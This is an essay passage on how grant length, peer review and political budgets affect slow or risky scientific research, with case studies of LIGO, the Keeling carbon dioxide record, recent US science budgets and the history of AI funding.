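The Howard Hughes scientists, who had long and forgiving support, published more. If that support had led many of them into ten-year projects, they should have published less, at least for a while. The freedom may have made them bolder, but there is no sign that they took on longer projects.

Citation counts are a poor measure of whether grants and careers push scientists towards quick results, because they don't show how long each paper took and they leave out unfinished projects. Azoulay and colleagues could follow their scientists for 11 to 13 years after the appointments, so someone who began a fifteen-year project in 1995 and worked on nothing else would have appeared to produce nothing. In the Pioneer evaluation, the winners' papers took longer to appear than those of scientists on R01s, which is a small clue about how long their research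 took. To learn more, researchers would have to record when each project started, including the ones that failed.

It can also be hard to say what counts as one project. Braben argues that modern grants could not have supported the physicist Max Planck, who worked for about twenty years before he founded quantum theory. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* replies that Planck worked on several problems in those years before he came across one that turned out to matter enormously, and that at each stage he could have told reviewers what he was doing. If that is right, a scientist could repeat Planck's career on a series of short grants, as long as the reviewers did not mind where the work was leading.

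The same difficulty affects a well-known claim that science is losing its boldness. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023 that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They used an index that can be written as

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c is the number that cite its references but not the paper. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, while one that builds on them scores close to −1.

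Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that databases often lack the reference lists of older papers. When a paper has no list, b and c are both zero, so it gets the maximum score of 1. They found that most of the decline disappeared when they removed these papers. Park's team has since replied that the decline remains after correcting for missing lists, and the dispute continues. Even a real decline would not show that short grants were to blame, since the index does not include how long the work took or who paid for it.

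### How reviewers treat risk

The Howard Hughes comparison was about scientists who already had forgiving support. For other scientists, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. It measured the risk in each period from the papers produced, then checked whether the NIH renewed the grant. The table compares the riskiest tenth of periods with the least risky tenth, after adjusting for differences between the scientists, their grants and their universities.

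| Sign of risk | Fall in the renewal rate | Fall relative to the least risky tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Papers did either extremely well or extremely badly | 9.5 percentage points | 20.5% |
| Papers were disruptive | 11.1 percentage points | 24.4% |
| The scientist moved away from her own earlier work | 6.9 percentage points | 15.2% |
| The scientist worked on something unlike the rest of her field | 4.0 percentage points | 9.5% |

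The disruptiveness measure is related to the disputed index, but the results on the other three measures are in the same direction. The penalty was larger for new investigators, who are harmed most by losing a grant.

A modest penalty for risky work adds up over a long project. When risk is measured by disruptiveness, the NIH renewed about 45% of the least risky grants and 34% of the riskiest. A scientist on five-year grants needs three renewals to keep a project going for twenty years. If each decision were independent, her chance of getting all three would be 9% with the least risky work and 4% with the riskiest. The penalty more than halves her chances, though even the safest project would probably lose its funding before the twenty years were over.

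Azoulay and Greenblatt had no data on unsuccessful applications, so they could not distinguish scientists whose renewals the NIH rejected from those who never applied for one. This matters most for the third row of the table, because a scientist who has changed direction may prefer to apply for a new grant. But the data cover only projects that had already won funding once. Reviewers may have rejected the riskiest ideas at that first stage, in which case the true penalty is larger.

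Some penalty for risk may be sensible, since some risky projects are bad. But when the NIH renewed risky grants, patents cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safer grants. If reviewers had judged projects only by their likely usefulness, the risky ones that barely passed should have been no more useful than the safe ones that barely passed. The higher citation rate among renewed risky grants is a hint, though not proof, that reviewers set the bar too high for risky projects.

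Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the NIH renewed grants for novel research more often than other grants. But *Do funding agencies select and enable risky research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) found that applicants to the European Research Council, which the European Union created to fund ambitious basic research, were less likely to win a grant if they had a history of highly novel papers. This was especially true of applicants early in their careers. Among some senior scientists, those who failed to get a grant later did less novel work than those who succeeded. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the unsuccessful applicants had learned that funders do not reward risky research.

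In an experiment that Kevin Boudreau and colleagues published in 2016, reviewers also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and even lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The NIH's renewals may look different because a novel project has already had several years to produce results by the time reviewers judge it again. If so, renewals would mainly help novel research that produces results quickly.

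The problem may lie partly in how funders combine their reviewers' opinions. NIH reviewers score each proposal from 1, the best, to 9. The agency averages the scores and funds the best-ranked proposals until the money runs out, with exceptions about 5% of the time. Suppose ten reviewers all give one proposal a 3, and give another 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The second proposal averages 3.1, so it ranks lower, even though three reviewers thought it exceptional.

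Many scientists would prefer the second proposal. For *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader showed biomedical scientists summaries of real projects with invented scores and asked which they would fund. The scientists were willing to accept an average 0.1 points worse for each extra point of variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The second proposal's scores have a variance of about 3, so these scientists would have accepted an average up to 0.3 points worse. Those who knew most about a subject were the most willing to back projects that divided the reviewers. Applying these experts' preferences to sets of expert scores from this and earlier research would have reversed about 10% of funding decisions.

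When Carson and colleagues cut the budget, participants tended to drop the projects that reviewers disagreed about, but they did not add many such projects when the budget rose. If real funders behave the same way, a period of tight budgets could make research more cautious, and restoring the money might not reverse this.

The participants had nothing to lose if a project failed, so they may have been braver than they would be on a real panel. A funder who looked for disagreement among reviewers would not have funded Capecchi's third project, because his reviewers all agreed it was hopeless. Reviewers could easily agree in the same way about a project that will have no results for ten years.

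### After tenure

If career pressure keeps scientists away from slow or risky work, they should do more of it once they have a permanent post. A team that followed more than 12,000 American professors in 15 disciplines reported in 2025 that many do. The professors' publication rates rose steeply in the years before tenure and peaked just before it. Afterwards they produced more novel and risky work, but fewer of their papers were highly cited.

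The timing fits the idea that a researcher facing a review does best to use safe methods until it is over. But professors also get older as they approach tenure, and age could change their work too. Lab Manager's *How Researcher Productivity Shifts and What It Means for Lab Operations* summarises research in the journal *Science* in which scientists kept producing novel work throughout their careers but became less likely to disrupt their fields. To account for age, the tenure team compared professors who had been working for the same number of years but received tenure at different times, and also looked at research careers outside the tenure system. These checks suggested that tenure itself marked a change.

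Professors in biology, chemistry and other laboratory subjects mostly kept publishing at a high rate, while those in mathematics, sociology and other subjects that don't need laboratories published much less. A mathematician with a permanent job is free to slow down, but a biologist still has to win grants to run her laboratory, and her students still need papers to find jobs of their own.

Some of those mathematicians may have started on problems that will take a decade. Others may have taken on more teaching, or lost interest. Publication records can't distinguish these groups, for the same reason that a funder can't tell slow research from wasted time. The fall in highly cited papers also has several possible explanations. Risky work fails more often, and novel papers can take years to become widely read, but some professors may also have put in less effort once nobody could dismiss them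 for it.

Scientists' accounts suggest that grants restrict them a good deal. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants, which funded research on COVID-19 and made decisions within 48 hours. They later surveyed the recipients, and Cowen reports in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) that 78% would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked, and that 57% spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that the changes included more ambitious programmes, new topics and ideas that others thought unlikely to work.

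These scientists had chosen to apply to an unusual funder and had benefited from it, so they may have been more frustrated with ordinary grants than their colleagues were. Their answers about being bolder with unrestricted money were also hypothetical, and the survey asked about freedom rather than time. Even research that promised quick and obvious benefits could struggle to get funding. Much of the work that Fast Grants paid for was urgent, and 64% of recipients said it would not have happened otherwise. The developers of Yale's spit test for COVID-19 could not get timely money from the university's own School of Public Health, although Yale's endowment exceeded $30 billion.

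### Longer grants for everyone

The Howard Hughes study, the renewal data and the tenure records all link the terms on which scientists work to the risks they take, but they don't show that giving everybody longer grants would produce more discoveries. The best way to find out would be to assign real grants of different lengths at random and wait for the results. Myers and Tham judged that such an experiment would cost too much, and that there are hardly any useful natural experiments because nearly all funders offer similar grants.

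They asked 4,175 American professors about imaginary grants instead. Each professor was offered a grant of a random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a random length, from two to ten years, and picked the two most important changes it would allow from a list of five. Overall, 36% chose working faster. Doubling the length of the grant made professors about four percentage points less likely to choose this, and less than one point more likely to choose riskier projects, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

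Doubling the length of a grant raised interest in riskier projects by about seven points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure. This makes sense because a ten-year grant does not postpone a tenure decision due in four years. Longer grants may therefore have the least effect on young scientists unless universities also change how they judge them.

Professors did not seem to want extra time very much. On average, they would have given up about $57,000 to extend a grant by a year, when the typical grant was worth about $780,000. They may have expected to win another grant when the first ran out. They were also thinking about the kind of research they already did, so someone who had long ago given up on an idea that needed twelve years would have little use for a grant that long. The grants in the survey were hypothetical, and only about 3% of invited professors completed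 it.

Longer grants would also leave fewer openings each year. An agency that can fund 1,000 grants at a time can award about 333 a year if they last three years, but only 111 if they last nine. Grantees would apply less often, which would ease the competition, but a rejected newcomer would have far fewer grants to compete for the next year.

Azoulay told MIT News that his results did not mean the NIH should become another Howard Hughes institute. He said the institute selected a small elite, and the next thousand scientists might use the same freedom less well. He added that society also benefits from the small improvements that follow a breakthrough, and that short, specific grants can fund these well. He favoured several kinds of grant and thought the right balance between them was unknown.

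Governments may even try to encourage risky research by making grants shorter. Everingham's *‘Two years is too short’* reports that a review of Australia's main grants programme proposed two-year grants for high-risk research. Scientists objected that administration would use up much of the time and that early-career researchers would suffer. The proposal could work for an idea that a quick experiment can test, because the funder would lose little if the idea failed. But it would exclude any risky idea that needs five years to show whether it is working. A funder that treats risky research and slow research alike may end up supporting only risky projects that produce quick results.

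Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects how recipients behave. That may be enough for slow research, because a small programme of very long grants would only need to attract the few professors who already have a slow project in mind and fund them until they finish. It could do this without making the average professor more patient.

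## Whether protected funding lasts for decades

A twenty-year grant helps a professor with a slow project only if the funder is still paying in the nineteenth year. By then the government will have changed several times, and whoever set up the programme will probably have retired. Bell Labs lost its protected funding when the government broke up AT&T. Two American projects have lasted more than forty years, one by building an instrument and the other by repeating a measurement.

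### Forty years to a detection

LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, looks for the ripples in space that Einstein predicted in 1916. Each of its two detectors sends laser light down two perpendicular four-kilometre arms, and a passing wave makes one arm longer than the other. The first wave LIGO detected, in September 2015, changed the arms' length by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton.

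The National Science Foundation (NSF) began paying for early studies for LIGO in 1975, according to SpaceNews. In 1984 the project reached the National Science Board, which oversees the foundation. Its advisers warned of large risks but thought the science important enough to justify a substantial investment. The board approved construction in 1990, according to Thorne and Weiss, two of LIGO's founders, and Congress provided the first year's money in 1991.

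Congress had nearly blocked the money in both years, according to the American Institute of Physics. Walter Massey, who became the foundation's director in 1991, told UChicago News that LIGO would be the largest project it had ever funded, and that many astronomers wanted the money for telescopes or other instruments already known to work. The astrophysicist Tony Tyson of Bell Labs told a House committee that LIGO wouldn't be sensitive enough. The Scientist's *Notebook* reports that Massey blamed scientists for helping Congress make cuts.

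Tyson's doubts were reasonable. The first detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 and found nothing. But the founders had always planned to build LIGO in two stages, because the leap from their prototypes to the advanced detectors was too great to make at once. LIGO measures the height of a wave, which shrinks in proportion to distance. A detector ten times as sensitive can therefore hear the same event from ten times as far away, and it covers

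10³ = 1,000

times as much space. In 2010 the LIGO team and its European partners forecast that the first detectors would catch a collision between two neutron stars about once in fifty years, and that the advanced ones might catch forty a year. The silence was what they should have expected.

The foundation could keep paying through those years because anyone could check LIGO's sensitivity, costs and schedule. According to AIP, a review in the mid-1990s approved a higher budget after a new director, Barry Barish, had reorganised the project, and his team then met every milestone. The detectors reached their design sensitivity in 2006, according to LIGO's own timeline. The board had approved the advanced version in 2004, so the upgrade did not depend on the first version finding anything.

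LIGO is therefore a long project with a short feedback interval, like the telescope that reaches a milestone every year. It also stayed fairly close to its budget. The 1991 proposal was for $211 million, and AIP's *LIGO* (1999) puts construction at almost $300 million, before the upgrades. By 2022 construction and upgrades had cost about $1.4 billion, according to Scientific American's *We Just Discovered the Sounds of Spacetime. Let's Keep Listening*. The foundation was the only sponsor of the first detectors, so a single hostile director could probably have ended the project in its early years. Research funders in Britain, Germany and Australia also contributed to the advanced version.

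LIGO's funding came under threat despite a Nobel Prize in 2017 and more than 300 detections. The White House's budget request for 2026 would have cut its yearly funding from $48 million to $29 million and closed one of its two detectors, according to The UnPopulist's *The Administration’s Foolish War on Basic Science*. LIGO uses both detectors to tell a gravitational wave, which reaches both, from a local vibration such as a passing lorry, which shakes only one. Its funding survived basically intact, according to Splice Today's *Science Still Struggling*.

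### The carbon dioxide record

Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano, in 1958. Within about two years he had published results showing a seasonal cycle, caused by plants growing and decaying, and signs that the gas was increasing from year to year. But he struggled to persuade anyone to pay for continued measurements.

Each new year of data looks much like the last, but the record becomes more valuable as it grows. If yearly fluctuations are independent and have a typical size σ, the error in a trend fitted to n years of measurements is about

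σ × √12 / n^1.5

Forty years of data therefore determine the trend eight times as precisely as ten years do. Data from a year that nobody measured are also hard to recover later. These are good reasons to keep measuring, but they don't help much when a scientist has to say in a grant application what is new about the work.

A shortage of money briefly stopped Keeling's measurements in 1964, according to a review of his memoir quoted by CO2.Earth. The reviewer calls monitoring "science's Cinderella, unloved and poorly paid". The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, where Keeling worked, is therefore not quite right to say in *Keeling Curve Lessons* that the programme has run without interruption.

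Keeling's son Ralph took over the CO2 measurements after his father died in 2005. He had about $700,000 a year from the NSF and the Department of Energy until the NSF stopped paying around 2010. According to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, he then cut staff and continued with about $350,000 and a sensor on loan from a private company. "Things have never been this dire before," he said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Budget Cuts Could Shut Down the Carbon Dioxide Monitors That First Warned*. He appealed to the public for donations, and in 2014 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, and his wife Wendy promised $500,000 over five years.

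Two stubborn scientists kept this record going by combining money from several sources, without the kind of institutional protection the NSF gave LIGO. Having several funders gave them some protection against any one agency's refusal. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has also made its own measurements on Mauna Loa since 1974, so some measurement there would have continued even if the Scripps programme had ended.

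But having several federal agencies as funders gives little protection, because they all answer to the same president and Congress, and one decision can remove them all. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NOAA by 27% and ending its remaining climate and ocean research programmes. It also proposed cuts to the NSF and the Energy Department's science office. San Diego Reader's *Keepers of the curve* describes the threat to Scripps.

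Congress kept NOAA's budget almost flat and rejected the plan to end the climate and ocean programmes (Zhang, 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts*). The White House tried again with its 2027 request, which would cut NOAA's budget by 28% and eliminate its research laboratories, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The President’s FY27 Budget Request*. The Senate's draft would give the agency $6.2 billion, about what it has now (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Meanwhile, Ralph Keeling has helped to organise scientists into a foundation to support long-term monitoring, as Revkin describes in *A Vital Challenge*.

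### Programmes that did not survive

LIGO and the Keeling record are famous because they lasted. Projects that lost their funding after a few years rarely become famous, so a researcher who studied only famous cases would conclude that long research usually succeeds and that funders usually keep their promises. This is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members that are left.

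To estimate how large the bias could be, suppose a programme has the same chance of surviving each year's budget, whatever happened in earlier years.

| Chance of surviving one year | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

If each programme had a 95% chance of keeping its funding each year, a country that started 100 forty-year programmes would finish about 13. Those 13 might produce enough discoveries to make a case for patience, even though most of the programmes were never finished.

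The best-documented failure is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the American government began to build under Texas. President Reagan approved it in 1987. Its ring would have been 87 kilometres long, and it would have reached several times the energy of the European accelerator where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

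The expected cost of the Superconducting Super Collider had risen from about $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. In their history *Tunnel Visions* (2015), Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb also blame its cancellation on poor management, the lack of foreign partners and the end of the Cold War. The accelerator also competed with the International Space Station for money. Bunk, a history website, calls LIGO's approval in the same years remarkable and credits the NSF's relative independence.

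LIGO was also far cheaper than the collider, which needed hundreds of millions of dollars every year and so was an obvious target for any politician who wanted to reduce the deficit. The collider's managers had milestones to report too, but some of them showed that the project was in trouble. Interim reviews are a sensible way to run a programme, but they protect a project only when the results are good, so slow research that has a bad fifth year may be cancelled before its tenth.

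Nobody seems to have compiled a full record of how long research programmes last. Studies of American government bodies give a rough idea, but they disagree. Herbert Kaufman found in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) that 148 of 175 organisations that existed in 1923, or 85%, still existed fifty years later. David Lewis found in "The Politics of Agency Termination" (2002) that 62% of agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997.

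Kaufman started with organisations that were already established in 1923, so he missed any that had closed soon after they were founded. Lewis followed agencies from their creation. The difference suggests that the first years are the most dangerous, and that a programme which has lasted twenty years is more likely to survive than the table implies. Neither study shows what the surviving agencies did, and an agency can keep its name and building while dropping its slow projects.

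### The American budgets of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the White House proposed the deepest cuts to civilian science in decades. The table compares its request for the 2026 budget year with what Congress passed early in 2026. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) and, for the last three rows, *Science Funding for FY26 Secured* (2026), an American Geophysical Union post.

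| Billions of dollars | 2025 | Requested for 2026 | Passed for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 47.0 | 27.9 | 47.5 |
| National Science Foundation | 9.1 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| NASA's science programmes | 7.3 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | 8.2 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| NOAA | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

Judged by total budgets, American science funding withstood an attempt at severe cuts. The White House asked to cut the NIH by 41% and the NSF by 57%. Congress, where the president's party controlled both chambers, gave the NIH 1% more and the NSF 3% less. It also barred the NSF from cutting any of its main divisions more than 5% below their 2024 level.

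Individual researchers fared worse than the totals suggest. By May 2025 the government had reportedly terminated more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). A scientist who loses a grant in its third year gains little from a later recovery in the agency's budget.

The courts have partly protected research funding. They have so far rejected attempts by several agencies to cap *indirect costs*, the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration, and Congress banned such changes by law for some agencies. The courts did less to protect terminated grants. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered the NIH to restore hundreds of them, but in August the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four, holding that researchers seeking their money should probably sue in a different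 court.

The NIH also made far fewer new grants, partly because of a policy that seems to favour long research. It usually pays a five-year grant in yearly instalments, but in 2025 it began spending half of its new-grant money on grants paid in full upfront. Suppose an agency has 100 units to spend each year, each grant costs 1 unit a year, and instalments on old grants take 80. The remaining 20 units would normally start 20 grants. If half of that money goes to five-year grants paid upfront, it starts only 2, while the other half starts 10, so the total falls to 12.

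That is a drop of 40%. The NIH's own estimates show nearly the same drop, from 10,086 new grants in 2024 to 6,095 in 2025. At the National Institute on Aging, the success rate for applications fell from 18% to 6%.

Paying in advance protects scientists who win grants, because the later years of their funding no longer depend on future budgets. The shortage of new grants would also fade as instalments on older grants ended, provided the budget held steady. But a young scientist can't wait five years for that, and Congress has limited how much the NIH may pay in advance.

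The NSF is weaker than its budget suggests. Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, calculates in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that its 2026 budget buys about as much as its 2006 budget did. Widder also reports that the agency has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. In April 2026 the White House dismissed the entire National Science Board, which had approved LIGO, and the seats were still empty in September.

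An agency can also try to close a project that Congress wants to keep. *Lawmakers fight to stop the Trump administration's dismantling of a $386M ocean* (Hammerschlag, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the NSF was dismantling a $386 million network of ocean instruments, and lawmakers demanded that it stop. Congress rescued the network later that month, according to *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not* (Mulkey, 2026). These instruments are useful because they stay in place for years, so restored funding can't repair the damage from even a short closure.

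Grawert (2026) warns in *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding* that the cuts and the attacks on agencies' independence could set American technology and health care back by decades. This forecast is less likely to come true under the enacted budgets than under the requested ones. The damage to researchers' trust may last longer. Manso's model implies that researchers explore only if they believe the promise of continued support, and a scientist choosing a ten-year project in 2026 has new reason to doubt it.

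The next budget was still undecided in November 2026, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. The House's spending committee backed cuts of 20% to the NSF and 17% to NASA's science, while the Senate's committee proposed small increases (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Senators from both parties were drafting a rule to keep the White House from influencing which medical research the NIH funds (Roll Call, 2026, *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking*).

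### What a smaller NIH would have missed

Politicians who cut research rarely see what they have lost, because the results would have come decades later. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat tried to estimate such a loss. They asked which grants would have disappeared if the NIH had been 40% smaller between 1980 and 2007.

Reviewers had scored every application, so the economists could identify the grants that made up the bottom 40% (Clancy, *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*). They then looked for links to those grants in the patents of 557 drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023 (Good Science Project, *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?*, 2025). A link was direct if a patent acknowledged a grant, and indirect if it cited a paper that a grant had funded.

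More than half of the drugs had some connection to the grants at risk, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may* names Gleevec, a leukaemia drug, and Truvada, which treats and prevents HIV infection.

This does not mean that half of the drugs would never have existed. Most of the links were indirect, and patents cite many papers. If a drug's patents cited only five NIH-funded papers, and each had a 40% chance of coming from a grant at risk, the chance of at least one link would be

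1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

Some of the cited papers must have been essential and others merely relevant, and a count of citations can't separate them. Another funder might have paid for some of the work. On the other hand, the method leaves out scientists who would have quit for lack of a grant. It also assumes that the NIH would have cut the projects its reviewers rated lowest, but the grants terminated in 2025 were not chosen by score.

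The finding is stronger as evidence about reviewers. If their scores had reliably identified useless research, few drugs would have had any link to the 40% of projects they scored lowest. A government that cuts medical research can't count on losing only useless projects, and it will have left office before anyone can tell which ones mattered.

### Newer designs

Governments and donors have recently tried to build protection into new institutions. The British government set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2023 with £800 million. Its founding law allows it to give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure and prevents ministers from dissolving it before 2032. Specialists called programme directors choose the topics, and each serves for only a few years.

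The law protects ARIA's existence but not its budget, which ministers still set. Short terms for directors bring in fresh ideas but reduce continuity, since a new director may have no interest in a predecessor's half-finished project. ARIA's first programmes are too recent to show whether it will keep funding one that goes eight years without a result.

Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques proposed the *focused research organisation*, a deliberately temporary institution for projects too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. A full-time team gets tens of millions of dollars for about five years to build one well-defined thing, such as a tool or dataset that many scientists need. Team members don't have to publish papers to keep their jobs.

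Convergent Research, an American charity, has launched several since 2021. One develops Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs, and mathematicians now use it widely. Lean already existed when that organisation began, so its success is better evidence that the design can sustain a useful tool than that it can start a new line of research. Another, E11 Bio, is developing cheaper ways to map the wiring of brains.

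The NSF adopted a similar idea in December 2025, when it announced Tech Labs. The programme is meant to give independent teams $10 million to $50 million a year, released as they meet milestones. This would suit a team building an instrument, but a mathematician partway through a proof could not write the milestones and might need more than five years to finish.

Tech Labs also depends on yearly budgets. It is run by an NSF division that Congress created in 2022 to turn research into technology. According to Widder, the White House's 2027 budget request would cut that division's funding by 43%.

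## Who paid for AGI research before it was profitable

People have been trying to build generally intelligent machines since the 1950s, and for most of that time nobody could sell anything that came close. It is fairly well known who funded the work, so its history offers a rough test of whether slow research depends on patient institutions or whether a series of short-term rewards would have produced the same result.

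### A summer grant and a military office

In 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, asked Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work on thinking machines. McCarthy and three colleagues proposed to start from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Weaver preferred to fund people he was sure of, and he was unsure about this proposal. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he and a colleague asked for changes before the foundation agreed to give $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer pay.

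Claude Shannon of Bell Labs and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM signed the proposal too, and firms paid their own staff to attend. IBM's interest soon cooled, and an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. The company was already making good money from ordinary computers, so it had more immediate work for its engineers.

The American military had fewer reasons to hurry. The Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the director of a military-funded laboratory made an unwritten agreement to give McCarthy and Marvin Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they agreed to supervise some graduate students.

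Funding grew after 1962, when the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, opened an office for computing. One MIT project had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. The office's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, told his superiors that AI was a key to better systems for commanding troops. The researchers felt free to ignore practical uses for the first 10 to 15 years. Allen Newell, who had helped write the Logic Theorist, recalled that such support had not been "in our wildest imaginings".

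This is good evidence that protected funding can start a field. The agency's military purpose protected its budget, while Licklider and his successors shielded the scientists from military demands. A few officials chose a few laboratories and trusted them, so this was not Polanyi's republic of science. AI was also a small part of much larger federal spending. Military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development funding in the 1950s, and the federal government financed most of the country's early digital computers, as the National Research Council notes. A patron who wanted only AI would have had to pay for the computers as well.

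### The winters

An *AI winter* is a period when funders lose interest in AI after it has disappointed them. During the first one, in the 1970s, the conditions on US funding changed more than the amounts did, contrary to the usual story that the money disappeared.

In 1969 DARPA's computing office gave AI its own budget line, so someone had to justify it every year. That year Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Defense Department to support basic research only if it had a "direct and apparent" military use. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill, who had no background in AI, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He was sceptical of most of it and especially harsh about robotics. DARPA raised some of the same questions in its own review and moved money out of robotics. The National Research Council found that funding for the three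 main university centres hardly fell, but that DARPA asked them for more interim reports and more tangible results.

Britain cut funding more deeply. For about a decade, serious AI research survived at only a few universities. Then, in 1983, the government and industry committed £350 million to an advanced computing programme, largely because they feared Japanese competition.

Speech recognition was one slow project affected by the new conditions. In 1971 DARPA promised $3 million a year for five years to groups trying to make a computer understand continuous speech, and it intended to fund them for another five. By the end of the first five years, a system called HARPY had at least come close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had agreed in advance how to run the tests, and the argument over the results helped to end the programme. DARPA did not fund speech research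 on a large scale again until 1984.

Two students from that programme, James and Janet Baker, continued the work. They used a purely statistical method to predict which words were likely to follow one another, while most of their colleagues were trying to give computers the rules of English. They worked at IBM until they grew frustrated with its reluctance to sell simple products, then joined a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which left the business within three years. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which supported itself with custom work, basic products and, from 1986, DARPA contracts. In 1997 they released a program that could take dictation at a natural pace, about 26 years after DARPA's first programme began. No single funder supported them for that long, and they were able to continue because they always found another, much as the Keelings did with their carbon dioxide record.

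AI had a commercial boom in the 1980s, built on *expert systems*, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules. The first one, which worked out the structure of organic molecules, took almost ten years to develop, with money from NASA and DARPA. Companies then bought expert systems to preserve what retiring employees knew, and start-ups sold expensive computers designed to run LISP, the programming language that most AI researchers used. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy.

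| Federal AI funding, millions of dollars | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44 | 82 | 86 |
| Applied research | 62 | 171 | 188 |
| Applied share of the total | 58% | 68% | 69% |

The share of spending that went to quick results grew, as pessimists about incentives would expect, but spending on basic research still nearly doubled. Success in applied research, or the hope of it, seems to have made basic research easier to fund.

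The market for LISP machines collapsed when ordinary engineering workstations became good enough to replace them. A small change in the facts or in working practice could make an expert system useless. DARPA's contractors had trouble meeting their milestones. By the mid-1990s the agency's budget for basic information science, which included its basic AI research, had fallen from $35 million a year to $22 million.

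In the late 1990s, North American customers were still spending about $250 million a year on expert systems. These systems look very much like a local optimum. Each improvement had brought in money, and the companies that pursued it were right to do so, but the systems that people now discuss as possible routes to AGI came from other lines of work.

### Neural networks in the lean years

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units, and LLMs are very large neural networks. The US Navy paid for some of the earliest neural network research in the 1950s, but by the 1970s most AI researchers had given up on the approach. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential demonstration of *backpropagation*, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how to adjust each connection.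 Interest revived for a few years, then faded again because other methods worked as well with less computing power.

Hinton spent most of this time in Canada. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity funded by government and private donors, had started funding AI in 1983. Its programme brought Hinton to the country in 1987 and later helped to keep Richard Sutton at the University of Alberta (Digital Journal, 2026). Sutton helped found *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Hinton preferred not to take money from the American military, and the institute paid him to do basic research with little teaching. In 2004 it started a new programme on neural computation under his leadership. Much of the money paid for meetings where a small, scattered group of people who still believed in neural networks could get informed opinions of their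 work.

*AI Is Not Rocket Science* (Leyton-Brown, Heeren and colleagues, 2025) traces the roots of modern AI to Hinton, Sutton and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. The paper, itself written by Canadian professors, acknowledges in a footnote that others made critical contributions. One of them was Jürgen Schmidhuber. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published a network that could remember information over long sequences, and Google used it for speech recognition and translation nearly twenty years later. Schmidhuber worked at a Swiss institute founded with the fortune of Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian businessman known for an artichoke liqueur.

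So several unrelated patrons between them sustained research on an unfashionable idea for 25 years. This cost little because most of the researchers already had university posts and needed only students, ordinary computers and somewhere to meet. They also didn't have to wait 25 years for feedback, since they could publish papers along the way, although leading conferences often rejected their work.

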